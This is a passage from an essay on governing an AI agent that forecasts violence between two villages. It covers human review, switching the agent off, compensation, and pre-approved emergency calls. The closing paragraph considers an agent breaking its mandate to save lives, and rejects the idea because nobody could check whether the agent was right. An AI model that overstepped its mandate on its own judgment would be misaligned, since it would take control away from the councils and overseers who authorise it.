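6. Let people see what the agent did, challenge it, switch it off and claim compensation.

In the village case, the agent finishes its calculation during the rains. It tells the aid agency's district officer that there is a 30% risk of some fighting between the two villages within six months if nobody acts. It adds that no one has tested this kind of forecast, and that it doesn't know whether the herders have another route to the river. The officer calls someone who knows the area. If the herders do have another route, the officer takes no further action, and the villagers have lost nothing.

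If they don't, the officer offers both councils help with planning for the dry season, and raises the river path once they have agreed to talk about water and grazing. The options might include leaving a strip of land unplanted, digging a second water point, or paying a bonus for early livestock sales and stating its purpose. The councils may reject all of them. They may also allow the agent to pay bonuses up to a fixed amount and introduce buyers to sellers, but forbid it to touch anyone's messages. After the dry season, an outside reviewer compares the record with what happened. A herder who sold his cattle because of a mistaken warning can ask for the difference in price.

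This process might take three weeks. That is quick enough if planting is more than a month away, but if the farmers plant next week, the cheapest solution will no longer be possible by the time the councils meet. The agency could shorten the process by agreeing on the mandate every year before the rains, when there is no particular dispute.

### Where the procedure is too slow

Some conflicts escalate much faster. Suppose a boy goes missing, someone blames the other village in a voice message, and within an hour 40 men are walking towards the river. The officer may be asleep or have no signal. An agent that is only allowed to write reports would then be unable to intervene, even though it might have helped to prevent a killing.

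The councils can prepare for this by approving a few emergency steps. For instance, the agent could phone two trusted elders in each village at once, tell them what it has detected, and connect them with each other. Such calls are open, easy to explain, and do little harm if the men turn out to be a search party. The agent would have to report each call to both councils within two days, and the permission would lapse after a year unless the councils renewed it.

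Online arguments can turn abusive in seconds, too quickly for anyone to get an official's approval, even by phone. A warning to the person who is typing, like the one Chang and colleagues tested, does not need approval each time because the user has chosen to receive it.

The hardest cases are those in which the people with authority are the danger. If the district police are planning an attack on the herders, the agent should not send them its forecast, and the village councils may be too frightened to act. The agency could name an outside body in advance, such as a UN office or a human rights commission, to receive such warnings, though that body might still respond too late. An agent could sometimes save lives by breaking its mandate, but an agent that was wrong about the police could also break its mandate, and the herders could not tell whether the agent was right.
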